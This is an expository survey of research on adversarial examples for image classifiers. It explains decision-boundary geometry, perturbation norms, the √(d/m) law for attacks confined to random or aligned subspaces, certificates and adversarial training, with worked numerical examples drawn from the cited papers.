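# What sparse and low-dimensional perturbations reveal about neural network decision boundaries

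## Decision boundaries and the ways of measuring a small change

A neural network classifier, trained on labelled examples, assigns one of K labels to an input such as a photograph. The photograph is represented as a list of d numbers, called its coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072, and every possible image of that size is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries.

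Researchers cannot draw a decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so they probe it by altering an input and recording whether the label changes. They call whoever looks for the alteration an attacker, even if that person means no harm. Some experiments let the attacker change only a few coordinates. Others let the attacker change any number of coordinates, but only by combining a few fixed directions, which span a low-dimensional subspace.

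Modern work began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the difference was often too slight for a person to notice. They named these altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it.

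### Scores, boundaries and bending

A classifier computes a score for each of K classes on an input x and returns the class with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The classifier's decision boundary includes only the inputs where the two highest scores are equal, because a tie between lower scores does not affect the label.

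Suppose an input has two coordinates, there are two classes, and the second class's score minus the first's is s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The classifier assigns class 1 where s is negative and class 2 where s is positive, so the boundary is the straight line s = 0. Because one equation defines it, a boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, barring degenerate points where the score difference has zero slope. It is a line or curve in the plane, a sheet in three dimensions, and a surface of dimension d − 1 in d dimensions. A classifier of small colour images with 3,072 input values therefore has boundaries of dimension 3,071.

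Each boundary point therefore has one direction perpendicular to the surface, called the normal, and d − 1 independent directions that run along the surface. The score difference rises fastest along the normal, which here is (3, 4). At the origin, s = −5, and the shortest path to the boundary follows the normal to the point (0.6, 0.8). The length of this path, 1, is the boundary distance of that input. A straight path at 60 degrees to the normal is twice as long, and one at 90 degrees never reaches the boundary.

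That calculation depends on the boundary being straight. The usual measure of how much a plane curve bends at a point is its curvature, 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. A tight bend has high curvature and a straight line has none. In more dimensions a surface can bend differently in different directions, and there are several ways to summarize the bending in one number. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying inside one region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. They define the curvature of the whole boundary as one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on it. For a flat boundary the balls can grow without limit, so the curvature is zero. This measure is pessimistic because one sharp fold, however far away, sets the value for the entire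 surface.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives a more local description. It computes the d − 1 principal curvatures at a single point, which are the amounts of bending along d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions within the surface. A curvature is positive where the boundary bends back towards the input and negative where it bends away. A saddle bends both ways, so its curvatures can average to zero even though it isn't flat. Both definitions need a smooth boundary, but many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases. Paiton and colleagues swapped in smooth activation functions before measuring curvature.

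An attacker can treat a boundary as "locally flat" if, over the distances the attack covers, it is close enough to a plane that a linear calculation predicts where the label changes. These distances vary between attacks, so the same boundary can be flat enough for one and too curved for another. At a sideways distance t, a surface of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by roughly κt²/2. In the example above, the attacker who moves along the normal goes no distance sideways, while the one who sets off at 60 degrees ends up 1.7 units to the side. With a radius of curvature of 10, the boundary there would be about 0.15 units from the tangent plane.

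### Four measures of length

So far "distance" has meant ordinary straight-line distance, but that is a choice. Write δ for the change to an input, with one entry δᵢ per coordinate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out three measures that most work on images uses, and a fourth, L1, belongs to the same family:

- L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all, whatever the size of each change.
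- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of Σδᵢ².
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single coordinate.

L1 and L2 are cases of the p-norm, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not change its L0 value. Numbers also depend on the scale of the coordinates. Carlini and Wagner scale every coordinate to between 0 and 1, so one brightness step in an 8-bit image is a change of 1/255. They count L0 in pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours has changed. If L0 is counted in coordinates instead, changing one pixel in a colour image can mean k = 3.

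The measures disagree about what is small. Take a colour image with 3,072 coordinates and compare two changes:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One coordinate by its full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second change is smaller by three of the measures, but about 32 times as large by L∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure comes closest to human perception, and none of them matches it perfectly. A perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, must therefore specify the norm.

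For a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate, the distance to the boundary measured in any true norm Lp is exactly |s(x)| divided by the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The number q is called the dual exponent of p. It is 2 when p is 2, 1 when p is ∞, and ∞ when p is 1. In the two-dimensional example, |s| = 5 at the origin and the weights are 3 and 4, so the L2 distance is 5/5 = 1, the L∞ distance is 5/7 ≈ 0.71, and the L1 distance is 5/4 = 1.25.

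An L∞ budget pairs with the L1 norm of the weights because it limits each coordinate separately, so the best attack on a linear score changes every coordinate by the full amount and the absolute weights add up. An L1 budget pairs with the L∞ norm because it limits the total change, so the best attack puts all of that change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. This attack is sparse even though the L1 constraint doesn't require sparsity. L0 has no matching norm on the weights. If coordinates could take any value, an attacker could cross a linear boundary by changing any single coordinate with a non-zero weight, so L0 is an interesting constraint only because pixel values have a limited range.

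### Small, sparse and low-dimensional

A change can be small in length, sparse (touching at most k coordinates), or confined to a given subspace of dimension m. Writers often conflate these properties, but none of them implies another. In the plane, an attacker confined to the direction (1, −1) has m = 1, the lowest possible dimension, but crosses the example boundary only with the change (−5, 5), which alters both coordinates and has length 7.1. An attacker who may alter only x₂ crosses with a change of 1.25, which is sparse but longer than the shortest change that crosses the boundary.

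Sparse and low-dimensional changes are the two kinds most easily confused, because a change to, say, coordinates 5 and 12 lies in a two-dimensional subspace. In a low-dimensional attack the subspace is fixed in advance, whereas a sparse attacker, who may change any k coordinates, also chooses the subspace. Adding two changes from the same subspace gives another change in that subspace, but adding two changes to at most k coordinates can give a change to more than k. In three dimensions with k = 1, for example, the allowed changes form the three coordinate axes, and a step along one axis plus a step along another lands on none of them. In general, the sparse changes form a union of k-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of k coordinates out of d. With d = 3,072, there are 3,072 of these subspaces for k = 1, about 4.7 million for k = 2, and about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ for k = 5.

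How much an attacker gains by choosing which coordinates to change depends on how uneven the classifier's sensitivity is across them. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove the dual-exponent formula for an attacker confined to a subspace. When the subspace is a set of coordinates, the formula uses only the weights on those coordinates. If all the weights have the same size, choosing one set of k coordinates over another gains nothing. If one weight has size 1 and the other 3,071 have size 0.01, five coordinates drawn at random include the large weight about once in 614 draws, while an attacker who can choose the coordinates can always include it.

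In some experiments, Godfrey and colleagues chose coordinates at random and let the attacker change only those. In others, they limited the attacker to random perpendicular directions, each of which involves every coordinate. The first method produces changes that look sparse, but the attacker can't choose which coordinates are available. If such an attack does poorly, that is weak evidence about attacks that search for the most vulnerable coordinates, of which the one-pixel attack is the extreme case.

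### How many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score to explain how an imperceptible change to an input can move a classifier's score by a large amount. If every coordinate is raised by ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where its weight is negative, every coordinate's change increases the score. The total increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·d times their average, where d is the number of coordinates. For a given average, the increase therefore grows in proportion to d, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

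Put in numbers. Let the score have 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, and let ε be 8/255, eight brightness steps.

- In the best direction the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.
- With the same step sizes but random signs, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical movement is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.
- Changing one coordinate by its full range moves the score by 0.01.

The best direction moves the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as random signs do. This is why an image can still be classified correctly under visible random noise but misclassified after a much fainter, carefully chosen change. When all the weights are equal, a sparse attack would have to swing 97 coordinates through their full range to match the dense change, as the third figure shows. With the one heavy weight of the previous example, swinging that single coordinate moves the score by 1, compared with 0.99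 for the dense change. Accumulation explains why dense attacks work, but on its own it neither supports nor rules out the possibility that changing a few coordinates is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the training loss with respect to each input coordinate and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, a budget of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network classifying all ten digits, the same budget produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. This is decent evidence for the proposal, because the method takes only a single step computed from a linear approximation.

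Some evidence counts against a strict reading of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their inputs fall into regions within which the scores are exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false, which seems right if the assumption is that a single linear formula covers both images. But the argument that many small changes add up needs only that the slopes keep mostly the same signs from one region to the next, and a count of regions does not measure that. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) comes closer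 to measuring it. It reports that successful changes correlate less with the gradient at the original image as the allowed change grows, and that some point against the gradient, so the linear explanation looks best for small changes.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

A network's exact boundary distance at a given input is generally hard to compute, so researchers find upper and lower bounds for it. If an attack alters the label with a change of length r, the boundary distance is at most r. A proof that no change shorter than r alters the label, called a certificate, shows that the distance is at least r. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks and proofs as giving these upper and lower bounds, and add that proofs are much harder to obtain.

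A failed attack gives neither bound, because the boundary may be far away or the search may have been poor. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this problem with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Existing attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones, which suggested that distillation had moved the boundary much farther away. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then found adversarial examples for every image. Even repeating a search many times does not rule out a missed adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, but they concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where a gradient-based search would not find them.

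Szegedy and colleagues had already sketched an early form of certificate. For each layer, they computed a bound on how far the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Multiplying these bounds gives a limit L for the whole network. A change of L2 length r in the input moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, so the label is safe if the top score's lead is too large for such a movement to overturn. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the eight bounds they list multiply to about 790,000. If the top score led by 10, the certified distance would be around 0.000009, which is hundreds of times less than one brightness step in one coordinate, so the certificate is valid but nearly useless. Szegedy and colleagues point out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

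A successful attack within a subspace gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary in the full space, because the same change is available there. A certificate for the full space also covers every subspace. Neither result holds in reverse, because the full space allows changes that a subspace does not. Similarly, a certificate in one norm may not cover a change that is small in another. If coordinates range from 0 to 1, an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 does not cover changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1, a change of L2 length 1.

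Adversarial training, the most common defence, fits the network to the worst altered versions of the training images that an attack can find, rather than to the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change, within a chosen norm and budget, that makes the loss largest, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters to make that largest loss small. They approximate the inner search with repeated gradient steps, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step, which cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more, as expected from the cancellation argument. Adversarial training gives no certificate of robustness, because the inner search can miss the worst case. It also covers only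 changes within the chosen norm and budget, so a network trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 has not been trained on images in which a single coordinate changes from 0 to 1.

### The first hypothesis: rare pockets

Before the linear account, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. They suggested that the whole set might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains a member, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", with members close to virtually every test image. Later writers summarise this as the claim that adversarial examples are isolated, a word the original does not use. "Dense" here has its mathematical sense, in which a set can come arbitrarily close to every point while filling no volume. Several later papers say that adversarial examples occupy "dense regions"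 and mean nearly the opposite, that they fill solid stretches of the space.

Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), illustrate the analogy with a toy classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones that gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier almost never errs in testing, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They object that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks.

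The analogy cannot be literally true. The scores of these networks are continuous functions of the input, so if a wrong class leads at some point, it also leads throughout some small ball around that point, and any pocket must have volume. The pockets could still be tiny and scattered. The original evidence for this looser claim was the contrast with noise. On handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left it at 51%. But a contrast of this kind is expected even without pockets, because the random signs in noise tend to cancel. The same experiments included purely linear classifiers, whose regions are convex and cannot contain pockets. One of them needed an average change of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two deeper networks.

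Goodfellow and colleagues moved away from a digit along the gradient-sign direction and found wrong labels over a long, unbroken stretch of the line. A single line cannot show how wide the mislabeled region is in other directions. Paiton and colleagues measured many perpendicular directions around each image and report that the results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

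## Attacks confined to random subspaces: theorems and tests

A random subspace of dimension m samples the boundary in m directions at once, whereas a single line through an image samples it in only one. The experimenter draws the subspace without looking at the classifier, and the attacker then searches it for the shortest change that alters the label. Fawzi and colleagues call this semi-random noise, because the subspace is random but the change within it is adversarial. At m = 1 the attacker can only choose how far to move along a random line, and at m = d, the full input dimension, the attacker can move anywhere. If the boundary is flat, geometry determines how the required length varies between these extremes, so experimenters can compare their measurements with the flat-boundary prediction.

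### The √(d/m) law

If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an input, the shortest path to it in the full space has length r and runs along the unit normal n. An attacker confined to a subspace usually can't follow n, and the best available direction is the projection of n onto the subspace. If this projection has length α, each unit of travel in that direction brings the input α closer to the boundary, so the attacker has to travel r/α.

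To find α, we can rotate the space until the subspace lines up with the first m coordinate axes. Rotation preserves lengths, and n now points in a random direction relative to the axes. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The squared length of the projection is the sum of the first m squares, which averages m/d. α is therefore close to √(m/d), and the boundary lies at a distance of about r√(d/m) within the subspace.

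With m = 0.01d, the factor is √100 = 10. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour photograph lies 0.1 from the boundary in L2. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change of length 1. Spread over the image's 3,072 coordinates, that is less than five brightness steps each. Fawzi and colleagues stress that a person might still not notice such a change, even though it is mostly random and only mildly adversarial.

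When m = 1, the perturbation is ordinary random noise and the factor is of order √d, or about 55 for the small photograph and 388 for a 224 by 224 one. The law gives only an order of magnitude here, because a single random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. Along half of all random lines, the boundary is more than about 1.5√d times as far away as its nearest point, and along one in twenty it is more than 16√d times as far.

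The variation shrinks quickly as m grows. For a linear classifier with K classes, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two distances lies between √ζ₁·√(d/m) and √ζ₂·√(d/m), with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ. The corrections ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and the chosen δ but not on d, and both approach 1 for large m. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and networks usually take its images at 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, so d = 150,528. If m is 1% of d and δ is 0.00001, the ratio lies between 9.2 and 11.0 with probability of about 98%.

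### When the boundary bends

Curvature affects an attacker confined to a small subspace more than one who can follow the normal. With m = 0.01d, the attacker must travel 10r to move r along the normal, so the sideways component is about 9.95r. By the earlier estimate κt²/2, the boundary deviates from its tangent plane by about 50κr² over that distance. To keep this error below a tenth of r, κr must stay below 0.002, which means the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary.

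Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem with the same scaling. If κr is at most (0.2/ζ₂)·(m/d), the ratio of distances lies between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m), with probability above 1 − 4(K + 2)δ. For m/d = 0.01 and ζ₂ near 1, the theorem again requires a radius of curvature of at least 500 boundary distances, and it gives a ratio between roughly 9 and 15. For a single random line (m = 1) on ImageNet, the radius would have to exceed 750,000 boundary distances even if ζ₂ were 1, and the true ζ₂ is far larger.

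The κ in this theorem is the strict curvature measure introduced earlier, set by the sharpest fold anywhere on the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues apply it separately to each pair of classes, and only to competing classes close enough to matter. If they applied it to the whole boundary at once, the theorem would not cover even a linear classifier, because the boundaries between three classes meet at a corner, where the curvature is infinite.

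The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees the law except for a small probability of drawing a subspace where the law fails. The law may also hold for a boundary that violates the condition, since the most sharply curved part may be somewhere the attack never reaches. Measuring a ratio of 10 therefore doesn't show that the radius of curvature exceeds 500r. A ratio far from 10 would be more informative. For instance, an input inside a spherical region of radius 100r needs a change of only about 7.3r, because the boundary curves toward the input. If the search had found the shortest changes, such a result would be strong evidence against the condition.

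### Measured ratios

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks. Two were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The other two were VGG-F and VGG-19, larger convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, first within the subspace and then in the full space. They divided the ratio of the subspace length to the full-space length by √(d/m), so a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the law.

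The average scores rose from 1.00 to 1.10 as m/d fell from 1/4 to 1/100. The table compares scores for the smallest subspaces, which give the hardest test, with those a perfectly flat boundary between two classes would produce. The flat-boundary scores follow from the distribution of α at each m. They are not exactly 1 because the average of 1/α is slightly larger than √(d/m).

| Network and data | m at m/d = 1/100 | Measured score, mean ± standard deviation | Flat boundary, calculated |
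|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The averages are close. On MNIST the spread also matches, so the random choice of subspace explains nearly all of the variation between images. On ImageNet the spread is three or four times too large for the random choice to explain. Either the boundary bends by different amounts near different images, or the search came closer to the shortest change on some images than on others. The data can't show which is true, because both lengths come from an attack and are only upper bounds on the true distances. The attack also repeatedly treats the boundary as flat, though it checks the real label as it goes.

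Fawzi and colleagues also drew slices of the boundary in planes that contain the shortest change and one random direction. The curves looked nearly straight except at corners where boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. The curvature they estimated from one set of slices was small enough to satisfy the condition even at m = 0.001d. But they did not estimate κ, which is hard in so many dimensions. They acknowledge that the curvature of a slice is a different quantity. A slice through a random direction will usually miss the direction in which the surface bends most.

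In one demonstration, they used a non-random subspace, the span of many shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m of about 228. They searched it for the shortest change that would alter the network's label. The resulting image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple. Under the law for random subspaces, the change would need to be about 15 times as long as the distance to the boundary. The theorem doesn't cover subspaces built from words, but this one seems to have behaved much like a random one.

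### Success rates and other norms

Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbation lengths in L2. Godfrey and colleagues instead fixed the perturbation budget, varied the norm, and counted how often an attack within the budget succeeded. Their prediction starts from the dual-exponent formula, which divides the absolute value of a linear score s(x) by the Lq norm of its weights w, taken over only the m coordinates that the attacker may change.

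Now draw the m coordinates at random. The full sum Σ|wᵢ|^q has d terms and the attacker gets m of them, so the attacker's share averages m/d of the total. Taking the q-th root turns this into a norm of about (m/d)^(1/q) times the full one. An attack with budget ε therefore succeeds when

|s(x)| ≤ ε·(m/d)^(1/q)·‖w‖_q.

The budget and the subspace enter the formula only through the product ε(m/d)^(1/q), which acts as an effective budget. Two attacks with the same effective budget should therefore succeed equally often. Replacing the attacker's random share by its average is justified when m is large and no small group of weights dominates the sum.

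For p = 2 the effective budget is ε√(m/d), which is the law of Fawzi and colleagues in another form. For p = ∞ it is ε·m/d, a much larger reduction. To compensate, an attacker with 1% of the coordinates needs ten times the L2 budget but a hundred times the L∞ budget. A hundredfold increase from 8/255 is 3.1, more than three times the full range of a pixel value, so the attacker cannot compensate on real images.

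To test this, Godfrey and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. (ResNets are deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers.) They ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, the repeated-step search that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, and drew a new subspace for every image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested 32 budgets and 32 subspace dimensions on the whole validation set. For ImageNet, they were limited to eight of each, on 10,000 images. They also had to retune the step size, because with some standard choices the attack never used its full budget, which would have made large budgets look less effective than they are.

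Most of these subspaces came from randomly chosen coordinates. On MNIST, with the L2 norm, they repeated the experiment with random orthogonal directions and got similar results. This suggests that random pixels are about as useful to an attacker of this network as random combinations of all the pixels. They ran this check only for L2 because the derivation depends on lengths being preserved, and a rotation preserves L2 lengths but not L1 or L∞ lengths.

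The success curves for different dimensions spread apart when plotted against the raw budget, but they nearly coincide on all three networks, for both L2 and L∞, when plotted against the effective budget. This is good evidence for the law, though its precision is limited. Godfrey and colleagues show the agreement in plots without a measure of fit, and they spaced the budgets logarithmically, so a mismatch of 10% or 20% would be hard to see. They also counted as successes the images that the network already got wrong, which for the ImageNet network means about 27% at a budget of zero. All the curves for a given network therefore start at the same success rate, and only the rise above that rate tests the law.

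They also report that success fell markedly only when m dropped below about 10% of d. Under the linear law, this figure depends on the budgets tested. Shrinking the subspace shrinks the effective budget, and success falls once that budget is comparable to the boundary distances of many images. With smaller budgets, the fall would have begun at a larger share of the dimensions. The 10% figure is best read as a description of these networks over these budgets, not as a threshold below which a system is safe.

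### Why L1 is different

The law fails for p = 1, where the distance depends on the largest weight among the available coordinates. A random selection will often miss the largest weight in the network, so m matters. Under the law m would be irrelevant, because the dual exponent q is infinite and 1/q = 0. The averaging argument fails here because it applies to a sum over coordinates, and the distance depends on a maximum.

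Godfrey and colleagues replaced (m/d)^(1/q) with an estimate of the typical ratio of the largest weight in a random sample to the largest weight overall, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. For MNIST, with d = 784, the estimate is about 0.77 for 78 coordinates and 0.48 for eight. An attacker with 1% of the pixels would then need roughly twice the L1 budget, compared with ten times the L2 budget. The measured curves partly support this correction. They converge when m is a sizeable share of d, much as the original law predicts, and the correction is reasonably accurate in the lowest dimensions but too large in between.

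Some of the L1 data are suspect. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success dropped at the highest budgets. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the drop must reflect a failing search rather than the true boundary distance. A variant that moved only the most sensitive coordinate at each step did about as well at small budgets, struggled at large ones and failed on ImageNet, where its 16 steps could change at most 16 of 150,528 coordinates. This weakness matters for sparse attacks because the best L1 attack on a linear score is itself sparse.

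### Comparing the predictions

Godfrey and colleagues worked out how several earlier theories would predict that success varies with the subspace, although most of those theories concerned the dimension of the whole input space. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up gives ε·m/d for L∞. Fawzi and colleagues' geometry gives ε√(m/d) for L2. Analyses that replace a network by its gradient give the general form with 1/q after some extra steps. All of these agree with the measured curves, which is unsurprising because they are versions of the same linear calculation.

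The outlier is the analysis by Shafahi and colleagues, which relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather near the edge of any large region. Applied to subspaces, it would make an attack's success depend on ε times m raised to the power 1/2 − 1/min(2, p). For both L2 and L∞ that power is zero, so the subspace dimension m would make no difference at a fixed budget ε, but the experiments plainly show that it does.

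Godfrey and colleagues rightly stop short of calling this a refutation. Shafahi and colleagues wanted to show that adversarial examples must exist, and derived their result through a chain of inequalities. A lower bound on an attacker's success can be true without matching how that success varies. The comparison shows that linear behaviour predicts the effect of a subspace much better than the bound does, but it leaves open whether concentration of measure also makes adversarial examples unavoidable.

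### From random subspaces to aligned ones

In practice an attacker does not have to use a random subspace. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) tries to explain why attackers who see only a network's outputs succeed with so few directions. It cites one such attack, SimBA, which changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of ImageNet photographs, about 1% of the total, and succeeded more than 98% of the time.

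Their theory covers two-class classifiers and uses the L2 norm. The margin of an input is its score divided by the length of the score's gradient, which is the distance to the boundary if the score is linear. The alignment α of a subspace is the length of the unit gradient after projection onto the subspace. A subspace is "viable" at level α if its alignment reaches α for all but a small share of inputs. For a linear classifier, an attack with budget ε confined to a viable subspace changes the label of every input whose margin is at most αε. A random subspace has α close to √(m/d), so the theory includes the law of Fawzi and colleagues as a special case.

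For example, suppose d = 10,000 and inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so a typical input has length 100. Suppose also that the boundary is a plane through the origin, m = 100 and ε = 10. The alignment α is then about 0.1, so the attack can move any input within a distance of 1 from the plane across it. About 68% of the inputs on either side lie that close. Dohmatob and colleagues give this percentage for general d, ignoring chance variation in α. When their bound accounts for that variation, it guarantees that the attack succeeds on about 52% of these inputs for roughly 98% of subspaces at d = 10,000.

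For nonlinear classifiers, they assume that the gradient stays fairly constant, and they offer two versions of this assumption. In one, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and its length is at least β for most inputs. The attack then reaches inputs with margins up to αε/2, provided that ε is no more than αβ/L. For a random subspace with m = 0.01d, these requirements together mean that β/L, the distance over which the gradient could change by its own length, must be at least 200 times the margin. Fawzi and colleagues have a constant of 500 instead of 200, but both constants grow in proportion to d/m. The limit on ε is necessary because, if the target region is a ball and the input lies outside it, an attacker restricted to a line may miss the ball however large the budget.

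In the other version, the gradient changes by at most θ within some radius of each input, and the effective alignment falls from α to α − θ/β. A random subspace with m = 0.01d has an alignment of 0.1, so the gradient would have to stay constant to within 10%. A better-aligned subspace allows much larger changes. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a converse for convex score functions, that if no input has an alignment above α, the attack fails on every input with a margin above αε.

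Few real networks provably satisfy these assumptions. Dohmatob and colleagues establish them for networks with random intermediate weights, if the layers are wide enough, and for two-layer networks in the "lazy regime", where training barely moves the weights. The width condition in the first result is far from practice. Up to a constant, the narrowest layer must be wider than (log w)^(40L), where w is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. For two layers of about 1,000 units, that number is around 10⁶⁷. Both results also need an alignment that doesn't shrink as d grows, so a random subspace would qualify only if it contained a fixed share of all the dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues say they can't yet extend the theory to fully trained networks in general.

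They also tested attacks confined to random subspaces, using two-layer networks with simulated data and a fully trained LeNet that distinguished the digits 0 and 8. The attacks always succeeded at least as often as the bound predicted. An imperfect search can only understate how vulnerable a subspace is, so a success rate above the bound confirms it. However, the plotted bounds assume a gradient that never changes (θ = 0 over an unlimited radius). For the trained network, the test therefore compares the data with the flat-boundary formula, and the theorems don't explain the empirical agreement.

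The theory also explains why some small subspaces do much better than √(d/m). If m perpendicular directions capture 90% of the squared length of the gradient directions at many inputs, the theorem implies that at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. At an alignment of 0.5, the attacker needs about twice the boundary distance if the boundary is flat. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to do as well. On the networks they tested, Dohmatob and colleagues found one direction that stood out far above the rest and used it as a universal perturbation, a single change applied to many different inputs. Its success rose rapidly with the budget. Two-class tasks favour this outcome because every gradient of a linear two-class score points the same way.

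An attacker can even find a good subspace without any gradients. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricts changes to smooth patterns, the low-frequency waves also used in image compression. If the attacker keeps the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side of an image, m/d is 1/16, and the shortest change in a random subspace of that size would be four times as long as in the full space. But the paper reports that searching only among low frequencies consistently gave nearly optimal changes, until the subspace became very small. The networks' gradients evidently have larger components along smooth patterns than along random directions.

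*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, treats a case where a single random direction is enough. Suppose the inputs of one class are spread uniformly through a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Shifting all of them by a tenth of the radius in any one direction moves at least 97% of them out of the ball. This is still consistent with the √d penalty for random noise, because nearly all the volume of such a ball lies within about 1/d of the radius from its surface, and multiplying that distance by √d still gives a small number. The result depends entirely on the uniform spread of the inputs, which is a strong assumption about data.

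### Newer networks

The networks in these tests are all convolutional, except for the two-layer networks run on simulated data. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, are now used for many of the same tasks. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies how concentrated adversarial changes are for a vision transformer, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and an adversarially trained network.

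Their theoretical argument is again linear. To first order, the shortest change that makes one class overtake another is a multiple of the difference between two score gradients. It therefore lies in the space spanned by the gradients of all K scores, which has dimension at most K. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. But this space can differ between inputs and between steps of an attack, so the argument doesn't show that a single K-dimensional subspace works for every image.

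Liu and colleagues computed singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a matrix, for 1,000 images in each setting. About 70% of the relative changes in these values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The changes were as concentrated for the transformer as for the convolutional networks, and more concentrated for the adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that adversarial changes mostly affect a few patterns on newer architectures as well. The experiment does not test either law, because it did not compare random subspaces of different dimensions, and these percentages cannot be converted into a value of m.

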